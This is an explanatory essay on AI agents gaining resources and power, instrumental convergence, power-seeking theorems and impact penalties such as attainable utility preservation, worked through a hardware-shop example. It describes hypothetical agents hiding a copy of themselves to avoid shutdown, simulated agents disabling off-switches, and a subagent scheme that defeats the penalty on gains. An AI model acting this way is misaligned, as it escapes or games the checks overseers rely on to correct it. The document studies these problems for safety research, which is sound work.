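# Lawful accumulation of resources and power by AI agents: why markets reward what impact measures penalise

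## What it means for an AI agent to gain resources and power

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by acting in the world. An agent that runs a business can legally earn money, buy assets, sign contracts and win customers. Lawful accumulation means gaining money, assets, options or influence without breaking a law or contract or violating anyone's rights. Investors and customers generally reward it, and courts mostly allow it. However, some AI safety researchers have proposed an impact penalty, which lowers an agent's score when it changes the world, or its own abilities, more than some baseline would. Under at least one prominent penalty of this kind, a lawful gain in ability lowers the agent's score just as a loss does.

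The proposal builds on an older argument in AI safety. Money and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has reason to gather them even when its designers gave it a goal unrelated to wealth, or gave it the wrong goal by mistake.

### Agents, rewards and side effects

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A language model becomes such an agent when developers place it inside a larger system, where a user states an objective in plain words, the model writes a plan, and software carries out the plan and feeds the results back. The definition does not depend on how a system is built, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies much the same one to neural networks, theorem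 provers and anything else that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. For an agent whose final goal is a shop's yearly profit, getting a cheap lease is an instrumental goal.

In reinforcement learning, designers express an agent's goal as a reward, a number the agent receives for what it does. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. Rewards are easy to get wrong, mostly by leaving things out. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise doing so. This is a side effect, a change the agent makes while pursuing its goal that the goal did not call for.

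Some side effects matter much more than others. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct any mistake they notice before the agent starts again. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm in this game, but if it breaks an expensive machine on the way, correcting the reward does not repair the machine. Ideally, the agent would stay able to pursue the right goal even while pursuing a wrong one, but this is difficult to ensure because nobody has yet specified the right goal.

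### Attainable utility and power

Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present position if it acted as well as possible. An agent in a well-equipped factory has high attainable utility for making widgets even if it never makes one.

A single event tends to change attainable utility for many goals at once. Spilled paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that involves its products. Turner and colleagues build on this in attainable utility preservation (AUP), an impact penalty on actions that raise or lower the agent's attainable utility compared with doing nothing. They measure the change using auxiliary goals, which nobody asks the agent to pursue. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on the method.

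Power is the same idea averaged over goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They cite the saying "money is power", and point out that a person under physical restraint finds most goals harder to pursue and so has little power. Their formal version is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals R of [V(s) − R(s)]

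Here s is the agent's position and V(s) is its attainable utility for goal R from that position. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being there, because the agent has no control over it. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards carry, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as that weight increases.

For example, suppose each goal assigns every place a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one place forever has power 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can settle in whichever of two places has the higher reward has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The second agent has more power even though it may well stay where it is.

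Under this definition, an action seeks power only relative to another action the agent could have taken. Whether it does also depends on which goals are included in the average. If the only goal considered is being switched off, for example, the switched-off state counts as the most powerful.

One can also compare positions without averaging. On Tarsney's strictest definitions, one position confers more power than another if the agent can bring about from it everything it could from the other, and more. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might increase an agent's power in this sense. But Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely meet this standard, since most close off some possibilities while opening others. An agent that buys a building, for example, gains the use of the building but has less cash for other goals. Whether it has gained power overall depends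 on how one weighs the goals it can now serve better against those it can serve less well.

### Resources, options and influence

What an agent accumulates comes in several forms.

Resources are stocks that the agent can spend or use up, such as cash and computing power. Options are actions it has become able or entitled to take, for example because it has learned a skill, holds a licence to sell alcohol, or has a contract that lets it buy timber next year at this year's price. The boundary between the two is a matter of convenience. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) counts technology as a resource, and represents it as actions available only to an agent that has the prerequisites.

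Influence works through other people's choices. An agent has influence if its customers would struggle to switch to another supplier, or if an official returns its calls. Influence is a large part of why humans want wealth. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observes that people do much of their accumulating for social reasons, to gain status, mates, friends and influence.

Each form helps an agent gain the others, since cash pays for the licence, the licence brings in customers, and dependent customers bring in cash. An owner or a regulator can look up a bank balance, but the dependence of four hundred customers on one supplier may not appear in any account.

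Owning resources is also different from controlling them. If an AI agent runs a shop, the money in the shop's account belongs to the owner, but the agent's attainable utility depends on what it can direct. The agent has less power than the balance suggests if the owner can empty the account tomorrow, but it may have nearly all of that power if the owner has stopped supervising it.

### Instrumental convergence

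Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives an early version, in which "drives" are tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless something explicitly counteracts them. The stock example is a chess robot, whose only goal in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot runs on computers, so more computing power would help it, and so would money, which buys chess books and pays chess tutors. The robot's situation gives it reasons to acquire wealth, even though wealth is not part of its goal.

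Bostrom's version of the thesis, which is the usual one, holds that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chance of achieving the agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to file a tax return, but filing helps people with all sorts of aims by averting trouble that would get in their way.

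An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. If told to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then acquire equipment to check repeatedly that there really are 32. This holds only as long as acquiring more doesn't require the agent to give up anything that matters to it. Bostrom adds that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find further acquisition worthwhile, and that the strategic considerations in such cases are ones that "we do not currently fully comprehend". This second qualification applies directly to markets, where a shop with rivals is a small-scale example of such competition.

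Bostrom claims that resources would be useful to agents and that agents will therefore pursue them. Philosophers dispute whether the second claim follows from the first. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes of having many uses for money but being unwilling to rob a bank for it. Thorstad does hope to receive a salary every month, though, so scruples of this kind rule out robbery but still allow an agent to earn money lawfully.

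The thesis does not distinguish lawful from unlawful ways of gaining resources. When other parties hold resources, Omohundro writes, systems will be motivated to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade is on the list because, like the other four, it leaves the agent with more resources. Omohundro recommends building systems with cooperative goals and creating laws and enforcement for them, modelled on those that restrain people. Such laws would restrict most of the methods on the list but still allow ordinary trade.

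### One shop and five actions

A single example will serve for comparing the different ways of judging an agent. An AI agent runs a hardware shop, and the owner has told it to raise profits. The shop shares a goods lift with the business next door. This week the agent can do one of five things:

- (a) Wait.
- (b) Swap cash for stock of equal general use.
- (c) Lawfully buy a rival shop that is worth more to it than the price.
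- (d) Steal assets that leave it exactly as well placed as the purchase in (c) would.
- (e) Overload the shared lift to get a delivery upstairs in one trip, which ruins the lift.

While the agent waits, rent still falls due, customers still come in, and the rival may cut its prices. Waiting matters mainly as a baseline for comparing the other actions.

In the swap (b), the agent spends money on a stock of paint and garden tools. This makes some goals easier, such as serving customers in the spring rush, and others harder, such as paying an unexpected bill. "Equal general use" means that these changes balance out over a wide range of goals.

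The purchase (c) leaves the agent better placed even after it has paid. It acquires a second building and its stock, the rival's lease and supplier contracts, and customers who now have one fewer place to go, so it gains resources, options and influence. The seller is content because the price was more than the shop was worth to them, and the deal breaks no competition law.

The theft (d) is deliberately artificial. The stolen assets need not be the same as the purchased ones, but the theft leaves the agent in just as good a position as the purchase for every goal under consideration, even allowing for the chance of getting caught. A real thief would usually face that risk in everything it did next. The example sets this difference aside to isolate the manner of acquisition.

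In the shop example, shortcut (e) corresponds to the robot that breaks factory equipment. Both the neighbour and the agent lose the lift. The agent's loss matters to the example because attainable utility, as defined above, is the agent's own. If the lift had served only the neighbour, destroying it might have left the agent's abilities almost unchanged.

### Judging the act or the position

A court can easily distinguish the purchase (c) from the theft (d). The seller agreed to the sale and was paid, while the victim of the theft agreed to nothing and can demand the assets back. Market participants make the same distinction, since few of them will keep dealing with a known thief. A penalty on power depends on how the agent's position compares with the one it would otherwise have been in. By construction, the purchase and the theft leave the agent in equally good positions, so such a penalty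 may penalise both equally.

People disagree about which of these is the better guide to danger. A defender of the penalty can argue that the damage an agent with the wrong goal can do depends on the means it has, and that honestly earned money buys as much as stolen money. On this view, good conduct so far is only weak reassurance. Bostrom warns that an agent with a bad final goal might cooperate for as long as cooperation served that goal, then turn on people once its situation changed. The purchase also gives nobody a reason to investigate, as a theft would.

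Someone who sides with the court can answer that the theft, unlike the purchase, has a victim today. The theft is also evidence that the agent will override other people's rights when it benefits from doing so, which is close to what one would want to know before trusting it with more power. A measure that depends only on the resulting position leaves out this evidence and puts every growing business under suspicion, dangerous or not.

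Lawful accumulation could be the most dangerous thing a capable agent does on the way to its goals, but only if the agent keeps buying until the people around it can no longer refuse or correct it, and only if its goals are bad enough for that to matter. Someone who favours penalising impact might argue that it is the most dangerous because profit encourages it and no sanction opposes it. Supporting that claim requires showing that accumulation is riskier than theft or destruction. For a single hardware shop the claim is plainly false, since buying out a rival threatens nobody's safety and a ruined lift could hurt someone.

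## How impact penalties charge for lawful gains

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) assigns a penalty to each of the shop agent's five actions. Buying the rival, stealing equivalent assets and ruining the lift can all receive the same penalty because of how Turner and colleagues defined it in *Conservative Agency*. Their reason for penalising gains, though, concerned off-switches rather than wealth.

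### The formula term by term

An agent under AUP maximises the following reward in place of the one its designers wrote:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, wait)|

SCALE(s) = sum over auxiliary goals i of Q_i(s, wait)

Here, s is the agent's position, a is the action it is considering, and R is the designers' reward, such as this week's profit. Q_i(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now, and afterwards does whatever serves goal i best. The vertical bars drop the sign of each difference, so a fall of 5 and a rise of 5 both add 5 to the penalty.

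PENALTY is divided by SCALE because rewards have no natural unit. Converting every auxiliary reward from pounds to pence would multiply both PENALTY and SCALE by 100, leaving their ratio unchanged.

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the ratio matters, and at λ = 0 the agent ignores the ratio. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designers suspect they got the reward wrong, but this gives no rule for choosing it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists the lack of such a rule among the method's limitations, along with the need to compute attainable utility for every auxiliary goal and the lack of any guarantee about how often the agent will still do harm.

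### Scoring the five actions

Suppose the shop agent has three auxiliary goals: running a warehouse, repairing bicycles and fitting kitchens. Nobody wants it to do any of these. If it waits, it could score 10, 20 and 30 on them respectively. Suppose also that the rival will sell this week or not at all. The last column of the table shows what happens if the penalty counts only losses.

| Action | Attainable utility afterwards | PENALTY / SCALE | Counting losses only |
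| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Wait | 10, 20, 30 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Even swap | 10, 20, 30 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Buy the rival | 15, 30, 45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (d) Steal equivalent assets | 15, 30, 45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (e) Ruin the lift | 5, 10, 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the purchase, the differences are 5, 10 and 15, which add up to 30, and dividing by 60 gives a score of 0.5. The theft has the same differences, and the damage has them with the signs reversed. The formula uses absolute values, so all three score 0.5. It has no term for consent, ownership or law, so legality can affect the score only by changing what the agent can do next, which the example holds fixed.

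At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests, the penalty subtracts about 0.34 units of reward for each of the three actions. The agent will still buy the rival, or steal, if doing so brings in more reward than that.

The swap's zero penalty depends on a convenient choice of auxiliary goals. If the swap moved the three figures to 14, 16 and 30, the agent's average ability would be unchanged, but the penalty would be 8/60, or about 0.13. So AUP penalises changes in particular abilities even when power, the average over goals, stays the same. There is a good reason not to let gains cancel losses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. A measure of the agent's overall control might be the same before and after, and would then miss the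 loss of the sushi.

The formula treats small gains and losses alike, but only the penalty for losses has a maximum. An agent that loses every ability it has receives a penalty of exactly 1, because the unscaled penalty then equals the scale. An agent that triples every ability receives a penalty of 2, and larger gains raise it further without limit.

### Why the penalty covers gains at all

It seems odd to charge an agent for becoming more capable. If the worry is that the agent will destroy something the right goal needs, only losses should matter. Krakovna and colleagues took that view in relative reachability, the penalty they proposed in 2018. It asks how easily the agent could bring about each possible state of the world, and averages the reductions:

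penalty = average over states x of max(reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x from here, 0)

Reachability is 1 for the agent's current state and, with discounting, lower for states that take more steps to reach. The "max" discards increases in reachability. Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of their approach, in which each goal has the form "be in state x" and only losses are penalised. The last column of the table applies this losses-only rule to the shop's three goals, and there neither the purchase nor the theft receives a penalty.

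Turner and colleagues object that a losses-only penalty can let an agent avoid shutdown, and designers can correct a bad reward only if they can still stop the agent. Suppose that, if the shop agent waits this week, the owner will switch it off on Friday, and its attainable utilities for the three goals will drop to 1, 2 and 3. If it copies itself to a computer the owner does not know about, they stay at 10, 20 and 30. Compared with waiting, hiding only increases the agent's abilities, so a losses-only penalty does not penalise it. Under AUP the differences add up to 54 and the scale is 6, so the score is 9, eighteen times the score for buying the rival. In small simulated environments, both research groups found that some losses-only agents disabled an off-switch that agents under a suitable version of the full penalty left alone.

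The designers of AUP penalised gains to keep the agent correctable, and the penalty on the lawful purchase was a side effect. They could exempt gains that nobody minds, but then someone would have to specify which gains those are, and the method was meant to avoid that kind of list. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising all change hinders an agent from making desirable changes more than penalising only losses would.

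### Compared with what, and for how long

Every figure in the table depends on what "waiting" means. If the measure instead compares the agent's position with the one it started in, the agent is also penalised for changes it did not cause. It then has a reason to stop the rival from cutting prices if the cuts would hurt the shop's prospects. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the same conveyor belt, where the agent takes the sushi off before a hungry customer can eat it, because eating is irreversible.

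Another candidate baseline is the position the agent would be in if it had never acted. This penalises the agent every week it owns the rival's shop, like a wealth tax. The recurring penalty could restrain accumulation, but it also rewards the agent for undoing its own effects. In the standard example, a robot earns its reward for rescuing a vase from disposal, then throws the vase away to stop the penalty.

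AUP therefore uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. It penalises the agent once for buying the shop, but not for owning it afterwards. An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, however rich it is.

Because SCALE rises with the agent's abilities, the total penalty is lower when the agent accumulates the same gains in several steps. Say SCALE starts at 60 and the agent buys three rivals one after another, each adding 30 to its total attainable utility. The penalties are 30/60, 30/90 and 30/120, which add up to about 1.08. If it bought all three in one deal, the penalty would be 90/60, or 1.5. A growing business would spread out its purchases anyway.

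The stepwise comparison can also miss most of the gain from an opportunity that stays open. Q_i(s, wait) assumes that the agent acts as well as possible from next week on. If the rival's offer stands for a year, the agent can wait a week and then buy, so its attainable utility after waiting already includes the purchase, and buying today adds only a week's head start. Turner and colleagues found the same problem in the off-switch case. When shutdown is two steps away, an agent whose only auxiliary goal is staying on is penalised by 1 for disabling the switch at the first step, although the true gain is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 for the γ they used. They fix this by comparing "act, then wait for several steps" with "wait throughout". The fix works for the rival's offer only if the offer lapses within the steps compared.

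Measuring impact against inaction can mislead when inaction is itself a disaster. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a car is on a winding road and doing nothing means a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty for it. In a business, the same fault can make ordinary competence score like a large gain in power. If "waiting" includes not paying the rent, and losing the lease would cut the three figures to 5, 10 and 15, then paying the rent incurs a penalty of 30/30, or 1, twice the penalty for buying the rival.

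### Harm that costs the agent nothing

The penalty for ruining the lift is 0.5 only because the agent uses the lift too. The penalty would be 0 if only the neighbour used it, nobody made the agent pay for the damage, and the warehouse, the bicycles and the kitchens stayed as attainable for the agent as before.

Whether the penalty covers harm to other people depends on the auxiliary goals. Damage to a neighbour's lift would make a goal such as "keep every lift in the building running" harder to achieve, even if the agent never used that lift, so the penalty would include it. Goals drawn at random over all possible states of the world would often include one like this. For a realistic agent, though, designers can supply only a handful of goals, and harm that affects none of them goes unpenalised, however serious it is.

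An alternative is to measure other people's abilities directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines an individual's power from how well that person could attain each of their possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its axioms imply that each ability is raised to an exponent above 1, so a person gains power when capability moves from a goal they can barely attain to one they can attain fairly reliably. The neighbour's lift would count on a measure like this. The purchase of the rival might count too, because customers would have one fewer shop to choose from, which is a different reason than under AUP. The drawback is that someone has to model what each affected person can do, whereas an AUP agent only has to model itself.

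### Why a gain in power might be the dangerous part

Turner's case for focusing on the agent's own power rests on the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It holds that when an agent's goal conflicts with human interests, the best plan for that goal tends to be catastrophic because it involves gaining power. An agent told to make paperclips, for example, would harm people on a large scale only because taking control of their resources would let it make more paperclips. If the conjecture is right, an agent with no incentive to gain power also has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, so its designers could avoid the worst outcomes without getting its goal right.

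In 2020 Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true, and gave an ideal version of AUP an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe if it is. One reader offered the counterexample of a health assistant whose objective is maximised when the patient is dead, because the dead cannot fall ill. It could kill the patient without gaining any power. Turner replied that this would be a terrible accident, but not a catastrophe in the intended sense of a threat to humanity's future. That is a fair reply, but it means the conjecture doesn't cover smaller harms, which include nearly everything that could go wrong for a hardware shop.

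The conjecture concerns how much power an agent gains, regardless of how. It therefore gives no reason to treat buying resources more leniently than stealing them, or good agents more leniently than bad ones. Turner accepts that AUP would hold back an agent with excellent goals just as much.

The 2021 version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, provides the formal support. Its proofs work by counting. If the shop agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, only the situation it settles into matters. Suppose it can settle into any of three: being switched off, running a hardware shop, or running a garden centre. If a goal gives these situations rewards of 3, 1 and 0, there are six ways to distribute the same numbers among them. Being switched off gets the 3 in two of those arrangements, and in the other four the best plan keeps the agent running.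 With a hundred situations to settle into, being switched off would be best in one arrangement in a hundred.

The general theorem applies when one set of lasting situations contains a relabelled copy of a smaller set. If some technical conditions also hold, then for any goal, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Being switched off is a single inescapable situation, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

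Buying a rival is a less clear case, because the purchase also uses up cash. Turner and colleagues conjecture, extrapolating from their theorems, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also show that an action leading to more power is not always best for more goals. In one small environment, a move that leads to a power of 3/4 is best for a third of random goals, while a move that leads to a power of 2/3 is best for the rest.

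### What carries over to trained systems

The theorems apply to optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable, that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the optimality requirement. It covers any decision-making procedure that one can direct toward different outcomes by changing its parameters, including many that make mistakes. Turner adds in the dissertation that the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

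A result about "most settings" still doesn't show which setting a developer will end up with. Thorstad argues that rearranging rewards tells us little about this. If we swapped two values of a person who would help an old lady across the street, that person would prefer to rob her, but it does not follow that the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making crime more likely.

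Thorstad also imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains more lasting situations than anything else, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either that is right, and there is an easy way to neutralise dangerous agents, or a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, and the number of states was a poor guide to what it would choose. Arguments that count states also need an account of which goals training tends to produce, and the theorems don't provide one.

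*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) calls this reliance on an assumed spread of goals the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems, and defines power without assuming such a spread. Tarsney is more sympathetic, but expects the convergence towards power to predict behaviour mainly for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which a hardware shop does not have.

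The theorems and AUP both treat a reward function as if it specified the agent's goal. Turner later came to see this as a serious misconception, because reward in training works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system. On this view, training a system with a profit reward or an impact penalty does not necessarily give it the goal of making a profit or keeping its impact low.

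For the shop, the theorems are a weak reason to expect accumulation. A much stronger reason is that buying the rival raises profit, so if the agent pursues profit, we can expect it to buy the rival without averaging over possible goals.

### A penalty on the agent's own goal

Turner's revised penalty, from 2020, drops auxiliary goals and measures the agent's ability to achieve that known goal, the one it actually has. This closes a loophole that very capable agents could exploit in the original version. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches it and restrains it whenever it starts to pursue staying on for its own sake. The agent's measured ability to stay on would remain level while its ability to make money rose sharply.

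Three further changes follow from that. The penalty leaves out immediate reward, since otherwise the agent would pay for doing its job. It ignores losses, since a cautious plan often leaves the agent less able to maximise its own reward, and caution should not cost extra. And it has a new scale, because the old one made each gain cheaper as the agent grew. The result is:

charge = λ × max(V_next(a) − V_next(wait), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, wait))

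V_next(a) is the profit the agent could expect to make from next week onwards after action a. V(s) is the most it could make from now on, this week included, and Q(s, wait) is the most it could make if it waited this week. The denominator is therefore the profit the agent would lose by waiting this week. If that loss is zero, the agent waits.

Put numbers on the purchase, ignoring discounting. If the agent waits, it makes nothing this week and can make 100 afterwards. If it buys the rival, it makes nothing this week and can make 130 afterwards. If that is the best move available, the charge is λ × 30/30, which is λ. This holds for any pure reinvestment that is the agent's best move: the whole advantage lies in what it can do later, so top and bottom are equal and the agent bears the full charge. (With discounting the charge is λ/γ, slightly more.)

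Now suppose the best move is a clearance sale that makes 30 this week, and the owner takes the money home. The agent can still make 100 afterwards, so the charge is zero. The exemption for immediate reward works as intended here, because the owner is richer and the agent is no more powerful than before.

But most businesses keep some of their earnings. If the 30 stays in the till, the agent can spend it on stock, advertising or another shop. Say each pound kept makes a further k pounds of profit possible later. The sale then brings 30 now and 30k afterwards, and the charge is:

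λ × 30k / (30 + 30k) = λ × k / (1 + k)

The penalty is half of λ at k = 1 and 90% of λ at k = 9. The exemption still removes this week's 30 from the numerator, but when a profit-maximiser can reinvest, earning money also increases its ability to earn money. The exemption applies in full only if the owner withdraws the money or the agent has nothing useful to buy.

The revised penalty is larger than the original for lawful growth and smaller for damage. If ruining the lift speeds up this week's delivery but lowers later profits, the penalty is zero. Theft receives the same penalty as the sale if it brings in the same money.

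Turner proposed starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This avoids catastrophe if catastrophic plans incur much larger penalties than useful ones, for example ten times as large. A single enormous seizure of power might well meet that condition, but a string of purchases does not, because each one can be the best move available that week and so incur a penalty of about λ. A λ low enough to permit the first purchase also permits the hundredth, provided the hundredth is at least as profitable. The penalty therefore doesn't show when a successful shop has become a business that nobody can refuse.

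### The subagent objection

All these penalties measure what the agent itself can do. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that an agent could keep its own abilities unchanged and build a second agent to hold the power instead. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* brings the argument together with worked examples.

The shop agent might found a second company, put a copy of itself in charge with the same profit goal, and sign a contract that lets the copy veto any expansion by the shop. The shop agent's three figures stay at 10, 20 and 30 while the copy buys up the street. Founding a subsidiary is legal and common.

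Armstrong found that how much a subagent weakens an impact penalty depends on what the penalty restricts. A penalty for losing an ability still works, since the agent must keep its own abilities even if it hands power to a subagent, but a penalty for gaining an ability fails badly. AUP penalises both gains and losses, so a subagent lets the agent get around the limit on gains, which is the part of AUP that applies to accumulation, but not the limit on losses.

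Turner replied that the revised penalty should remove the agent's motive to build the copy. The copy would have to keep limiting the agent's ability to make profit for the penalty to stay at zero, and an agent that wants profit has no obvious reason to build such a copy. Armstrong answered that the agent could design the copy to restrain it for one turn and then pursue profit without limit, but to skip the restraint if construction finishes a turn late. Pausing for a turn during construction then makes no difference to expected profit, so building scores the same as waiting and the penalty is zero. Once the copy is running, the agent waits forever, which incurs no penalty.

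Turner largely agreed. The underlying fault is that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can change the quantity the penalty measures. Turner still expected a fix, because earlier objections to AUP had looked fatal but turned out to be repairable. However, Turner gave only a 25% chance that any simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. Two years later, Turner wrote in the dissertation that it contained no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

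## Why markets and the law reward the same gains

An economist judging one of the shop agent's actions would look for costs that the agent imposes on other people without compensating them, and a judge would look for a right that the agent has violated. They will usually find neither when the agent buys its rival, but AUP still penalises the purchase.

### Losses that run through prices

An externality is an effect on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, start from the traditional division between technological externalities, where one party's action directly changes another's wellbeing or profit, and pecuniary externalities, which work only through prices. The ruined lift is a technological externality, because the neighbour now has to carry stock upstairs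 whatever happens to prices. If the agent uses its second shop to get a bulk discount and sells paint for less, a third shop across town loses money. That loss is a pecuniary externality, because it comes only through the price of paint.

Economists have long held that pecuniary externalities do not make a competitive economy less efficient. An economy is efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, credit Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954) with showing this.

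Say the third shop sells 100 tins of paint a month at £10 each, and competition from the agent pushes its price down to £9, at which it sells 90. The shop loses £90 on those 90 tins and its customers save £90, so the two cancel. The shop also loses the profit on the ten tins it no longer sells, but this is perhaps only £5, because a shop expands until the last tin costs about as much to supply as it brings in. If the price had fallen by only 10p, the transfer to customers would be about £10 and the lost profit on abandoned sales about 5p. Cutting the price change to a tenth cuts this uncancelled loss to a hundredth, which is why economists ignore it when price changes are small.

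The argument concerns only the total, and the third shopkeeper is still £95 poorer. The seller's agreement to a price shows that the rival shop is worth more to the agent than to the seller. A theft provides no such evidence, although it might also look harmless if only the total counted, because the thief gains what the victim loses. If theft went unpunished, people would also spend more money on locks that they could have spent on stock.

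The result depends on several conditions. Preferences and production must be mathematically well behaved. Markets must be complete, meaning people can trade everything that matters to them, including insurance against every future event. Everyone must also be a price taker, too small to move prices alone.

The standard argument assumes price taking, which may not hold once an agent buys a rival. With one fewer competitor, the agent may be able to charge £12 for paint that costs £8 to supply. A customer who would have paid £10 then goes without, and nobody gains what that customer loses. Greenwald and Stiglitz accept that price effects have real consequences for welfare where monopoly already distorts an economy. So the standard argument applies to a business's growth while the business is small relative to its market, but stops applying roughly when the business gains influence.

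### Missing insurance and poor information

Even without monopoly, complete markets are a demanding assumption. Lee and Zeckhauser point out that people cannot insure their earning ability and businesses cannot insure their profits, and they build an example to show why this matters.

Two groups of producers each make one good and trade with each other. There are two equally likely kinds of year, and each group produces more easily in a different kind. Producers must decide in advance how to split their effort between the two kinds of year, and nobody can buy insurance. In equilibrium, each producer makes 1.115 units in its good year and 0.4425 in its bad year, and has an expected utility of 1.2091. If every producer shifted effort towards its good year, making 1.2035 units then and 0.3983 in its bad year, everyone's expected utility would rise to 1.2106.

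Producers favour output in their bad years because that is when they are poor. But extra output in one group's good years lowers the price that the other group pays in those same years, when the other group is poor. No single producer is large enough to affect that price, so none takes this benefit into account. The outcome is inefficient even though all these effects work through prices.

The improvement is only about 0.1%, though the numbers were chosen for illustration. In Lee and Zeckhauser's other example, producers take too much risk in equilibrium instead of too little, which is a bigger obstacle to correcting the problem. Missing insurance suggests that some intervention would help, but not which one.

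Greenwald and Stiglitz give a general test. Starting from an economy without taxes, the net gain from introducing a small tax is:

net gain = Π − B

Π is the change in firms' profits, and B is the change in what households must spend to stay as well off as before. Both count only changes that come through factors other than the prices people currently pay, such as pollution or the average quality of goods on sale. If no such factors respond to the tax, both terms are zero and the tax achieves nothing. If some do, the economy is efficient only if Π and B happen to cancel exactly. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off where information is poor or markets are incomplete, which they take to be true of practically all economies.

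In the simplest case, sellers know the quality of each item and buyers know only the average. Any small tax that raises average quality then brings a net gain. Suppose the shop agent expands by selling flimsy cordless drills, lawfully described, to customers who cannot tell them from sturdy ones. Average quality falls, so customers will pay less for any drill. Sellers of good drills lose money because of the lower price, even though the agent has broken no rule.

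This gives economists a reason to tax some lawful gains, but AUP penalises gains for a different reason. Neither Π nor B includes a term for what the agent could do next year. A corrective tax depends on how an activity affects people, so an agent that doubled its abilities without affecting anyone would owe nothing.

The calculation could include ability as a source of risk. If owning a second shop makes the agent more likely to cause harm that nobody can make it pay for, the people exposed to that harm are worse off even before it happens. They cannot buy insurance against it, so no price reflects the risk. An economist could accept this as an externality, but someone would have to estimate the probability of harm.

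### Competitive loss in court

English judges reached a similar position on competitive harm. In the 1880s a group of shipowners formed an association to keep the tea trade from China to themselves. They gave a 5% rebate to customers who shipped only with members, and barred their agents from working with outsiders. When the Mogul company, which they had excluded, sent ships to collect tea, the association sent more ships and undercut its prices. Mogul sued for its losses.

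The Court of Appeal ruled against Mogul in *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co* (1889). Lord Justice Bowen said that a trader may not defraud, intimidate or obstruct a competitor, or deliberately bring about a violation of the competitor's rights. The shipowners had done none of these things, and had only pursued "to the bitter end a war of competition". Lord Justice Fry thought that drawing a line between fair and unfair competition was beyond the power of the courts.

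The House of Lords upheld the result two years later in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*. Lord Bramwell imagined a small town whose two shopkeepers warn a would-be third that they will cut prices and can afford to do so for longer. He saw no crime in this, and no grounds for the newcomer to sue. However, most of the judges thought the association's members could not have enforced their agreement against one another. Today the Competition Act 1998 would prohibit such a cartel, but when a business acts alone, a competitor's loss is still not in itself a legal injury.

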